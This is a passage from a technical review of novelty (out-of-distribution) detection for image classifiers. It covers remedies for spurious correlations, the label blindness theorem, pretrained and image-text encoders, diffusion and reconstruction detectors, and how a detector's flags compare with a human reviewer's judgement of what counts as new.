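Ming and colleagues tried five training methods meant to make predictions stable across environments, but none improved detection much. The best was group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group of images has the highest loss. It lowered the energy score's FPR95 for spurious inputs from 74.22% to 70.79% on Waterbirds and from 71.28% to 68.77% on CelebA. Both reductions are smaller than the variation between runs.

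Zhang and Ranganath argue that these methods failed because they did not break the link between background and label. The outcome depends heavily on the choice of groups. If one group contains every image with water and the other every image with land, Group DRO can change the weight given to each background, but water still predicts waterbirds just as well. The software used for most of the tests requires every group to contain every class, which rules out a separate group for waterbirds on land.

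Another of the five methods trains the network to learn features that don't predict the background. But when 90% of waterbirds appear on water, features that identify the bird also predict the background with 90% accuracy, so the method penalises the network for recognising birds.

#### Reweighting

Zhang and Ranganath's own remedy is to give each training image with label $y$ and background $z$ the weight

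$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

With balanced classes and a correlation of 0.9, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The two groups then contribute equally to the loss, and the background no longer predicts the label.

On Waterbirds with a correlation of 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score on spurious inputs from 0.821 to 0.869. The standard errors are about 0.016 each, so the gain is real but modest. Reweighting worked about as well when the researchers used the outer border of each image in place of a background label.

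For distance scores, they added a penalty on background information in the features, measured after reweighting so that it does not discourage features that identify birds. The penalty generally improved detection with Mahalanobis distance, but not on ColorMNIST, and the results on CelebA with a correlation of 0.9 varied too much to tell.

The penalty trains the network not to represent the background. If it succeeded completely, no feature score could detect a familiar bird in a strange place. In practice, it removed only some of the background information, and detection of non-spurious inputs was generally as good as before or better.

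#### Training on images without the object

Regmi's method, ASCOOD, has the largest gain on Waterbirds. It makes artificial novel images from the training images:

1. Compute how strongly each pixel affects the logit of the correct class. The pixels with the largest effects should mostly belong to the object.
2. Change those pixels by a large multiple of that effect, which ruins the object but leaves the background intact. The change also tends to raise the correct class's logit, so the result is a difficult example.
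3. Train the network to classify the original image correctly and to give every class the same probability for the ruined copy.

The method also standardises the feature vectors to limit overconfidence. Compared with ordinary training using softmax probability, it reduced FPR95 from 60.41% to 11.37% on spurious Waterbirds images and from 56.00% to 42.62% on CelebA. Accuracy on the familiar classes barely changed.

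The Waterbirds result is less general than it looks because the training closely resembles the test. The test images are scenes without birds, and the method trains the network on scenes whose birds it has destroyed. Neither set includes scenes with a new object added, such as a boat on a lake. The choice of novel training examples clearly matters, since using photographs of cars gave an FPR95 of 33% on Waterbirds and 100% on CelebA.

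#### Random backgrounds

Wang and colleagues break the correlation by training on known objects pasted onto random backgrounds. This raised their COCO network's AUROC from 0.590 to 0.836 when the known test objects also had replaced backgrounds. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the network could have treated signs of pasting as familiar. The known test images were pasted together like the new training images, while the unknown ones were ordinary photographs.

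The tests with unaltered photographs avoid this problem. In these tests, the AUROC rose only from 0.672 to 0.695 for the six unknown classes, but from 0.749 to 0.856 for photographs from iNaturalist. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 80.1% to 76.4%, because the background is often a useful clue in ordinary photographs.

For datasets without outlined objects, BackMix uses the network's own activations to estimate where the object is. It then pastes a square from the background of one image onto another and keeps the second image's label. On a CIFAR-10 test with some classes held out, this raised the AUROC of softmax probability from 0.677 to 0.913. Two stronger methods improved much less, from 0.898 to 0.910 and from 0.907 to 0.942. Random backgrounds therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit as those methods.

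#### Better classification is not the same as better detection

Work in 2026 has continued to improve classification when shortcuts fail. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and background that the network handles worst. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds the exceptions to a shortcut by slightly altering every training image after training. The predicted label changes far more often for exceptions than for images that follow the shortcut, which usually keep theirs. Giving the exceptions more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

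Correction is often incomplete. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a network misclassified nearly all the exceptions in one version of a synthetic dataset. After correction with Group DRO, it still misclassified about half of them.

A large gain in worst-group accuracy may not help a novelty detector. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy does not show that the features have lost the spurious attribute. Some methods retrain only the output layer so that it relies less on the background. This can change softmax probability and energy, but it does not change the features $h(x)$, so the Mahalanobis distance from a boat to the waterbirds stays the same.

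Training the whole network can also worsen detection. When Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained networks on Waterbirds, the networks generally became worse at detecting scenes without birds, especially with scores computed from features.

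## Detectors that use features learned without labels or by other models

Most of the detectors described so far measure novelty in the features of the classifier they protect, so they cannot use information that the classifier's training removed. One remedy is to use features from a network trained in another way, such as without labels, on a much broader collection of images, with captions, or to reconstruct its input. Each kind of training preserves some, but not all, of the differences between inputs that a classifier would drop.

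### Training without labels

Self-supervised training gives a network a task that a computer can generate from the images alone. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different images different features. Another method rotates the images and trains the network to recognise the rotation.

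A network trained to classify cats, airplanes and trucks can treat all cats alike. A network trained with SimCLR has to tell one cat photograph from another, which encourages it to learn details that might also distinguish a dog from a cat. But SimCLR also trains the network to ignore whatever its random alterations to the photographs change, such as colour.

The training task determines what information the features keep. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) analyzes the case where the task is unrelated to the property that makes an input new.

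### The label blindness theorem

The theorem uses mutual information, measured here in bits. If $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ and $H(y \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known, then $I(z; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid z)$. Two definitions describe a representation $z$ of an image $x$ learned for a task with answer $y$:

- $z$ is sufficient if $I(x; y \mid z) = 0$. Anyone who knows $z$ would learn nothing more about the answer from the image itself.
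- $z$ is minimal if it is sufficient and one can compute it from any other sufficient representation $s$, so that $z = f(s)$ for some function $f$.

Suppose a dataset shows four people, each with one of two expressions, and all eight combinations are equally common. The task is to name the person, which takes 2 bits. A representation that records both person and expression contains 3 bits, and one that records only the person contains 2. Both are sufficient for the task, but only the second is minimal, because the first can be reduced to it by deleting the expression.

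The theorem assumes that an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_1$ alone determines the answer $y_1$ to the training task. The learner chooses a sufficient $z$ that minimises $I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1)$, the same objective as in the earlier proof about single-domain training. Then $I(x_2; z) = 0$, so the representation contains no information about $x_2$. A short version of the proof, for a $z$ that the image fully determines, has four steps:

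1. Every sufficient $z$ has the same $I(z; y_1)$, namely $H(y_1)$. The second term is therefore constant, and the learner simply minimises $I(x; z)$, which equals $H(z)$.
2. The uncertainty in $z$ splits into $H(z) = I(z; x_1) + H(z \mid x_1)$. The first part is at least $H(y_1)$, because $x_1$ determines $y_1$.
3. The choice $z = y_1$ is sufficient and has an uncertainty of exactly $H(y_1)$. A minimiser can do no worse, so its $H(z \mid x_1)$ must be zero.
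4. That makes $z$ a function of $x_1$ alone, and $x_1$ is independent of $x_2$.

In the example, $x_1$ is the person and $x_2$ is the expression. Leaving one expression out of the training data would not help, because the mix of people stays the same and the task still does not require the expression. Images of a new expression then have the same distribution of features as images of familiar ones, so by the equal-features argument, every feature score has an AUROC of 0.5.

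#### When a little information remains

Real properties are rarely exactly independent, so Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to extend the result. For a label with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible values, it limits how often anyone can guess the label correctly from $z$:

$$H_b(e) + P(e)\log(|\mathcal{Y}| - 1) \ge H(y) - I(z; y)$$

Here $P(e)$ is the probability of a wrong guess, and $H_b(e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. If the question is only whether an input is new, there are two possible answers and the second term vanishes. With equal numbers of new and familiar inputs, the minimum error rates are:

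| Information in the features about novelty | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.01 bits | 44% |
| 0.1 bits | 32% |
| 0.5 bits | 11% |

These limits apply to the best possible detector, and one designed without examples of the novelty will usually do worse. But the limits weaken quickly as the features become more informative, so a detector with even slightly informative features is not certain to fail almost completely.

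#### How well the premises hold

SimCLR does not quite fit the theorem's first premise, because facial expression can help the network tell apart two photographs of the same person. It probably helps only a little, since hair, pose and lighting are usually enough to distinguish photographs.

The second premise, minimality, is less realistic, for the same reasons as in the single-domain proof. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily remove all unneeded information, so an encoder that ignores the difference between smiling and neutral faces might still respond to a screaming face.

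The single-domain proof applies the theorem's reasoning to supervised training too, so that reasoning isn't specific to learning without labels. Labels make the training task more likely to be related to the classes people care about.

#### No free generalization

An older result is broader and needs fewer assumptions. In *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) prove that if a representation $z'$ contains less information about $x$ than another representation $z$ does, some label exists that $z$ helps to predict and $z'$ does not help to predict at all. Any representation that discards information about $x$ therefore has a label it cannot predict. They construct the label from what $z'$ is missing, by finding a $y$ that is independent of $z'$ but that, together with $z'$, determines $x$.

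This rules out a compressed representation that works for every conceivable kind of novelty, but the label that a representation misses may be one nobody would use. Suppose images A, B and C are equally likely, and $z'$ records only whether the image is A. If a label separates B from C and is independent of $z'$, A must get its label by a coin flip. Otherwise, knowing that the image is A would reveal something about the label. The theorem allows such partly random labels, whereas an overseer's idea of novelty normally depends only on what the image shows.

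Label blindness is the more useful result for someone choosing a detector because it identifies which property will be missing.

### Holding out classes from the same dataset

Common benchmarks can hide this kind of failure. If the familiar images are faces and the novel ones are trucks, a detector can tell them apart without representing facial expressions. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore designed the adjacent OOD benchmark, which holds out a random 25% of a dataset's classes as novel and trains on the rest. They repeated each test with three splits.

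They used three datasets: faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car, and 101 kinds of food. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s. The supervised one used softmax probability as its score, and the figures are AUROCs:

| Training and score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
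| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |

The detectors trained without labels were close to chance on faces and cars. When the novel images came from CIFAR-10 instead, SimCLR with nearest neighbours reached 0.997 on the network trained on faces and 0.981 on the one trained on cars. The face features hardly separated one expression from another, even though they separated faces from unrelated objects almost perfectly.

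SimCLR did better when the classes looked less alike. With a quarter of CIFAR-10's classes held out, it scored 0.776 and the supervised network scored 0.853.

These results fit the theorem but do not confirm its explanation. Yang, Yu and Desell did not measure how much information about expressions or car models the features held, so the features may have held this information and the distance scores may have given it too little weight. The mouth and eyebrows did not stand out in their map of which parts of a face most affected a SimCLR network, but this is a single illustration.

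The supervised detector also performed poorly, so labels only partly solve the problem. A network trained to separate 147 car models may still not represent what is different about the other 49.

How much these failures matter depends on the application. Yang, Yu and Desell argue that almost any real system may meet new classes that resemble its training data. For example, a dataset of diseases collected today cannot include future ones. But they accept that a dataset of Second World War aircraft could be practically complete. A detector that treats a new disease as familiar may also be good enough if it only needs to detect whether any disease is present.

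### Large pretrained encoders

In these tests, SimCLR learned only from the familiar dataset. A pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 has learned from a far wider range of images, so its features contain distinctions that a model would not learn from any narrow dataset. It can also remain frozen, with no further training on the familiar data.

The strongest results for this approach come from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all the familiar images, without using their class labels, and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance. The novel images in the last two columns show objects that are hard to distinguish from those in ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. The AUROC rose steeply with the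 size of the encoder:

| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 vs NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

*BootOOD* (2025) lists an average AUROC of 0.619 for Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-200's near-OOD images when the features come from a classifier trained on that dataset. With features from the large DINOv3 encoder, the average is 0.887. Most of that difference must come from the features, because the scoring methods are so similar.

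A larger encoder did not always help. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.997 to 0.983 as the encoder grew. On text, the language model Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.903 on the virtual-assistant requests in CLINC, compared with 0.791 for a frozen BERT. But BERT was slightly better at separating film reviews from other kinds of text, with an AUROC of 0.965 compared with 0.951 for Qwen3-4B.

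These successes without labels do not contradict the label blindness theorem, because what an encoder learns from a huge variety of pictures depends on the objects they show. The encoder's own training data also probably included many of the "novel" objects, so they are new only relative to the familiar dataset.

#### Other domains and unseen tissue types

Novelty that only a specialist would notice is much harder to detect. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to frozen DINOv2 features on eight datasets, each covering one domain. They measured the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of novel ones. This swaps the roles of familiar and novel images in the FPR95 used elsewhere in this field. Lower is still better, and chance is 95%.

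For images of colon tissue, a detector set to catch 95% of novel images also flagged 0.35% of familiar images when the novel images came from other domains. When the novel images came from held-out types of colon tissue, it flagged 100% of familiar images.

The 100% figure is worse than chance and implies that about 5% of the images of unseen tissue types looked more typical than any familiar image. It describes the hardest images, so the features may still contain some information about tissue type. The AUROC for held-out classes averaged 0.623 across all eight datasets, which is poor but better than chance. The rate for held-out classes was lowest for clothing (63%) and satellite images (65%), where classes differ in outline or colour.

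As in the earlier tests with narrow training data, further training helped with held-out classes but harmed detection of other domains. These are average rates over the eight datasets, all with Mahalanobis distance:

| Features | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.09% | 81.21% |
| DINOv2, trained further on the familiar classes | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the familiar classes | 25.55% | 70.12% |
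| ResNet-50, trained with DINOv2 as a teacher | 13.94% | 59.07% |

The last row is the paper's own method. It computes DINOv2's mean features for each class, removes the directions in which those means differ, and trains the ResNet-50 both to classify and to predict what remains, which should mostly describe style and domain. DINOv2 is needed only during training. The method roughly halved the error on other domains and also helped with held-out classes, but a rate of 59% would still make the detector impractical for most uses.

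A detector can also use both sets of features in sequence. *Domain Feature Collapse* first uses pretrained features to reject images from other domains, then checks the rest with a detector based on the trained classifier. Averaging the two scores would work less well, because each would add errors where the other is accurate.

Further training on a broad dataset can also harm detection. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv2 on ImageNet's thousand classes and found that detection got worse on three of four sets of novel images. They attribute the difficulty to the number of classes and get better results by dividing the classes into groups, each with its own final layers.

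### Image-text models

Models such as CLIP learn to match images with their captions. The captions provide information that images alone lack about the distinctions people make in words. A detector can compare an image with the written names of the familiar classes and treat it as novel if none fits well.

Yang, Yu and Desell tested CLIPN, a version of CLIP that also learns when a description does not apply, on their adjacent OOD benchmark. The scoring rule that worked best for cars and food reached AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.849 on them, well above the supervised network's. On facial expressions, the same rule reached 0.442, and the best of the three rules reached only 0.587.

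They attribute the difference to the captions in the training data. Pictures with the name of a car model in the caption usually show that car, whereas pictures captioned "angry" often show something other than a face, such as a clenched fist. The model had therefore learned little about angry faces from the word. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on examples and not on a measurement of how often captions match images.

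The success on cars also depends on the held-out car models having appeared in CLIPN's training data. A car released after that data was collected would be a harder test.

Captions can also leave out visual detail. Zhao and colleagues compared several frozen encoders of similar size, with ImageNet as the familiar data. On four common sets of novel images, DINOv2 with nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 54% for a CLIP-type model. On two sets designed to closely resemble the familiar classes, the figures were 9% and 77%. They argue that because a caption describes the whole image, training a model to match it does little to preserve details the caption omits. DINOv2 is trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which requires such details.

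### Reconstruction and diffusion models

A model that generates or redraws images must represent much more of their appearance than a classifier does. This makes it sensitive to details such as texture, but does not identify which details matter for detection.

Li and colleagues point out a basic difficulty with using the likelihood of an image as its novelty score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is new are proportional to

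$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

Deciding whether an image is new requires comparing its probability under the distribution of new images with its probability under the familiar distribution. A generative model trained on familiar images estimates only the second. An image can be improbable under the familiar distribution and even less probable under any realistic source of new images, so improving the model may not improve detection. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

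Diffusion models can have the same problem. In a comparison that Barkley and colleagues reproduce, a diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, which means that in about 91% of random pairs, the model assigned the higher likelihood to the house number.

Reconstruction methods detect novelty without using likelihoods. One method hides parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, has a diffusion model trained on familiar images fill them in, and measures how much the result differs from the original. In the same comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it scored 0.992 on house numbers but only 0.604 on CIFAR-100 and 0.557 on celebrity faces. Yang, Yu and Desell found that on the adjacent OOD benchmark it scored between 0.516 and 0.553 on all three datasets with either of two measures of difference.

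A likely reason is that much of the hidden half of an unfamiliar car can be predicted from the visible half, so a model that has learned to draw cars can complete a new one well. Reconstruction is more promising for detecting a foreign mark on a familiar object. The diffusion detector, for example, flagged ink of every colour equally well.

#### Diffusion on features

Barkley and colleagues instead trained a small diffusion model on frozen features. It estimates $s(z)$, the direction and rate at which the log density rises fastest, and combines this with the curvature of the log density:

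$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\nabla_z s(z)\bigr)$$

For a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa = d$, so $T = \lVert z \rVert^2/d$. Typical points have $T$ close to 1, while the centre, where the density is highest, has $T = 0$. The detector flags both unusually low and unusually high values of $T$, so unlike a density score, it can flag a point too close to the centre.

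The choice between the more elaborate score and Mahalanobis distance mattered less as the features improved. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the elaborate score averaged 0.614 with the small encoder, compared with 0.707 for Mahalanobis distance. With the large encoder, the averages were 0.882 and 0.887. The elaborate score is computed from the features, so it cannot recover anything that the encoder removed.

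### Training with example outliers

Outlier exposure changes the features by showing the network examples of novelty during training. The usual loss adds a second term for these examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,\ell\bigl(f(x'), u\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The network now has to represent whatever separates the outliers from the familiar images. In the toy problem where only $x_1$ determines the label, outliers with extreme values of $x_2$ would train the network to keep $x_2$, but not to represent a third property that did not vary among the examples.

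The outliers are a guess at the inputs that will appear in use. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that fully representative examples are hard to find, so researchers usually use a large and varied collection instead, such as general web text for a language task.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with other photographs of objects as the outliers. Detection improved on most tests with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The network also became more than 10% less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, which is a serious drawback if the overseer wants the system to handle such changes.

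Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class. The network put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes than to cups and skyscrapers.

Artificial outliers avoid the need to collect real ones, but a network trained on them can also learn the wrong distinctions. In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) trained networks to separate one class of real images from generated imitations of it. As training continued, the networks got better at this task and at detecting some novel classes, such as lizards, but worse at detecting pickup trucks.

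### Looking for what the features leave unexplained

A detector can check how much of the input the features account for, instead of trying to make the features complete. The resulting score depends on the input as well as on $h(x)$, so the equal-features argument does not apply to it.

Sivaprasad and Fritz build their version on B-cos networks, a design in which the computation for any given image reduces to a single linear map, $\theta(x)$. Training pushes this map to line up with the parts of the image that produce the output, so it serves as an explanation of what the network used. The novelty score measures how far the explanation and the image differ in direction:

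$$G(x) = 1 - \cos\bigl(\theta(x), x\bigr)$$

Suppose an image consists of two numbers and the network uses only the first. The images (3, 0) and (3, 4) then have the same features and the same explanation, (3, 0). The first image matches its explanation exactly and scores 0. For the second, the cosine is 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6, so the detector gives a score of 0.4, which reflects content the network did not use.

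The score does not show whether the unexplained part of an image is new. If familiar images often had a 4 in the second position, perhaps because of a busy background, those images would score 0.4 too. The method works best when the amount left unexplained is about the same for all familiar images.

The full detector adds this score to a conventional one, the distance to the two nearest familiar images in feature space. In one test, each CIFAR-10 class served in turn as the only familiar class, and the novel images came from the CIFAR-100 class hardest to distinguish from it, such as wolves for dogs. The full detector had an average AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.894 for the best earlier method. Adding the new score raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs but made no difference for trucks.

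On photographs of manufactured parts with small defects, the combined detector scored 0.893, up from 0.864 for the same earlier method. PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with patches from familiar images, scored 0.991. Storing local detail was far more effective on these images than measuring what the network's features did not capture.

Sivaprasad and Fritz also report that the new score reduced missed anomalies by about 40% across three datasets. That figure depends on using labelled anomalies to choose the best threshold for each class, and a deployed detector would not have those labels.

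The method also requires some advance knowledge of the novelty. For defects, the score compares the explanation with the image, but for new kinds of objects it compares the explanation with the features of a later layer. In the second case, the detector can find only what the later layers ignore, because anything the earlier layers removed is missing from both sides of the comparison.

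## Comparing the model's judgement of novelty with a human overseer's

Every detector has kinds of novelty it handles badly, so whoever deploys one has to decide which inputs it should flag and then check that it flags them. The check compares a person's view of whether the system was prepared for an input with the side of the threshold on which the input's score falls. There are four possible outcomes:

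| Person | Detector | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | A house number given to a network trained on animals and vehicles | Someone reviews the input, as intended |
| Familiar | Familiar | An ordinary photograph of a cat | The answer goes through, right or wrong |
| New | Familiar | A dog with the features of a cat | A wrong answer goes through and nobody looks at it |
| Familiar | New | An ostrich in close-up | Someone reviews an input that needed no review |

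Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD dataset, zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50's confidence in its correct answer fell only from about 100% to 98%. By its ViM score, the photograph was more familiar than over 99% of photographs of new kinds of object before the zoom, but only 61.6% of them afterwards. To catch more than 62% of the new objects, a detector using ViM would also have to flag the zoomed-in ostrich.

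Cluttered photographs also cause false alarms. When an ImageNet photograph shows objects from several of the thousand classes, the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that scores based on this uncertainty separated such photographs from photographs of new objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

One false alarm does little harm, but novelty is usually rare, so false alarms can far outnumber useful ones. Suppose one input in 1,000 is new, and a detector flags 95% of new inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 95 useful alarms and 4,995 false ones. Reviewers may stop paying attention, or raise the threshold and let more new inputs through. A new input that the detector misses is harder to correct than a false alarm because it never reaches a reviewer.

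### What should a detector flag?

Researchers who want a detector to flag only new classes, as in *COOkeD*, can label the test data without referring to any particular classifier, but they assume that the classifier recognises familiar classes however they look. Other researchers want the detector to flag any shift. Li and colleagues advise designers to decide whether a system should handle mild shifts or flag them, and only then to choose a method.

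Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should accept an input $x$ when the deployed model's answer $f(x)$ matches the correct answer $y$, and reject it otherwise. The detector should therefore reject every new class, since the model has no correct answer to give, and any familiar objects it misclassifies. The other two positions, accepting every shifted image of a familiar class or rejecting every one, become special cases in which the model classifies all of those images correctly or none of them.

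Real models fall in between. Averly and Chao tested a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP on images of ImageNet's classes from other sources. "Accepted" is the share that passed as familiar by softmax probability, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images:

| Images of familiar classes | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
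| New photographs, collected a decade later | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Other styles (ImageNet-R) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Photographs chosen because a network got them wrong | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

The standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 76% of the sketches, so accepting every sketch would let those errors through, while rejecting every sketch would discard the 24% it gets right. The more robust CLIP model also accepted more of the shifted images. The largest CLIP model tested classified 87.7% of the ImageNet-R images correctly and accepted 96.1% of them. Someone who wants every shift flagged would call that a detection failure, but someone who cares only about errors would mostly be satisfied.

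Averly and Chao also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified familiar images, rather than 95% of all familiar images. This threshold can be stricter because misclassified familiar images tend to have low confidence. It caught more new-class images with every score they tested. Softmax probability was generally the best score for finding errors on familiar classes, but no score was best for detecting new classes across all models.

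The errors-only position, which counts an input as novel exactly when the model gets it wrong, comes closest to what an overseer fears, but it includes inputs that are merely ambiguous. It also ignores correct answers that the model reached for a bad reason, such as identifying a waterbird from the water around it. An overseer deciding what training data to collect next may also want to know about unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right.

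*TrustLoRA* (2025), which also aims to flag only errors, reports that shifts in appearance made the wrong answers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 much harder to separate from its right ones. They also made new classes harder to tell from familiar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing between types of shift because they carry different risks and call for different remedies. For example, noisy images may only need denoising, while a new class needs a new label.

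### ImageNet-OOD

To find out what detectors respond to, Yang and colleagues needed images that were new in content but otherwise like ImageNet's. They took them from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's thousand classes come from, so that both sets had been collected the same way. They removed the thousand classes along with any broader or narrower categories. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because ImageNet already has ice cream. They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap inconsistently, and classes that people confuse by eye, such as violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

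They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. These are average AUROCs for four of the scores. The first two columns count only new objects as novel, and the last two count everything the classifier gets wrong, including every new object:

| Score | New objects vs familiar photographs | New objects vs sketches of familiar classes | Errors, with familiar photographs | Errors, with sketches |
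|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 | 0.768 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 | 0.510 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 | 0.472 |

All four scores tended to rate a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. The nearest-neighbour score did so in about 74% of pairs. An overseer who wants new classes flagged would want the opposite ranking. This ranking could suit an overseer who wants errors flagged, because classifiers get most sketches wrong, but the last column shows that the feature distances were near chance at detecting errors.

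Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-R to check whether the scores respond more strongly to the sketches only because the sketches are farther from ImageNet than the new objects are. They measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbour with a separate network trained without labels. At equal distances, the energy, ViM and ReAct scores still responded more strongly to a change of style than to a new object (ReAct limits unusually high activations).

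The maximum logit's small advantage over softmax on new objects was also misleading. It ranked the new objects almost exactly as softmax did. Its advantage came from rating misclassified familiar photographs as more familiar, which raises the AUROC for new classes and lowers it for errors.

In another test, Yang and colleagues ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. They argue that nothing is familiar to an untrained network, so every AUROC should be 0.5. The detectors scored about 0.5 on new objects, but higher on blurred images and lower on noisy ones. The argument is a little too strict for Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features with those of training images and so has a reference for what is familiar even when the network has learned nothing. But the test shows that a score can respond to blur without any learned knowledge of objects.

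ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so these results say little about a dog among cats.

### Is it harmless to ignore a difference?

One could defend a detector that misses this kind of novelty because the classifier can't register it either. A change that leaves the features the same also leaves the answer the same, so the network responds just as it would to a familiar input.

If $h(x') = h(x)$, where $x$ is familiar and $x'$ is new, the network gives the same answer for both. Whether this is reassuring depends on the correct answer for $x'$.

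- If the correct answer is also the same for both, the network is right about $x'$ whenever it is right about $x$, and the argument holds. A digit classifier that discards colour cannot be misled by a red 7.
- If the correct answer differs, being right about $x$ guarantees being wrong about $x'$, with the same confidence. This is what happens when a dog receives the features of a cat.

The overseer has to know whether the correct answer depends on the property, because this varies with the task and cannot be determined from the model's features.

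The defence also fails when the features change but the score barely does. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1 around a class mean, the detector accepted squared distances below about 6. Suppose the log odds of the correct class are 5 at the mean and fall by 0.3 for each unit increase in the high-variance feature. For an input 20 units above the mean on that feature, the log odds are −1, so the probability of the correct class drops from 99% to 27%. The squared distance is 20²/100 = 4, so the detector accepts the input. The ink marks on skin photographs may be a real example, since accuracy fell sharply with some of the colours that detectors were worst at detecting.

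A property that does not affect the answer can still be worth noticing as a sign of something else. An unfamiliar hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray does not change the diagnosis, but it suggests a different scanner and different patients.

### Rangoli, microscopes and sleeping cats

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared what people see as a single concept with how networks represent it. They used two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and 100 images of each concept. The unfamiliar concepts were microscope images and rangoli, decorative patterns from South Asia. For each concept they averaged the features and scaled the average to sum to one, which gave a typical pattern $Q$. They scaled each image's features in the same way to get $P$, and measured the mismatch by

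$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Images of cats, dogs and cars matched their own concept's pattern well. Rangoli and microscope images matched theirs much less closely, although a person would recognise each set as one kind of thing. The networks also spread these unfamiliar images across many labels. ResNet-50's most common label covered 22% of rangoli images and 15% of microscope images, while MobileNetV2's covered 14% and 12%. The five most common labels covered 37–63% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 89–99% for cats, dogs and cars. Part of that difference may be due to the researchers merging breeds of cat and dog into single groups.

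A detector could miss the rangoli images even though their features are scattered, because each image could lie close to a different familiar class. The study did not test a detector with a threshold. An overseer would see a hundred such images as examples of one new category, but the network may match them to many familiar classes.

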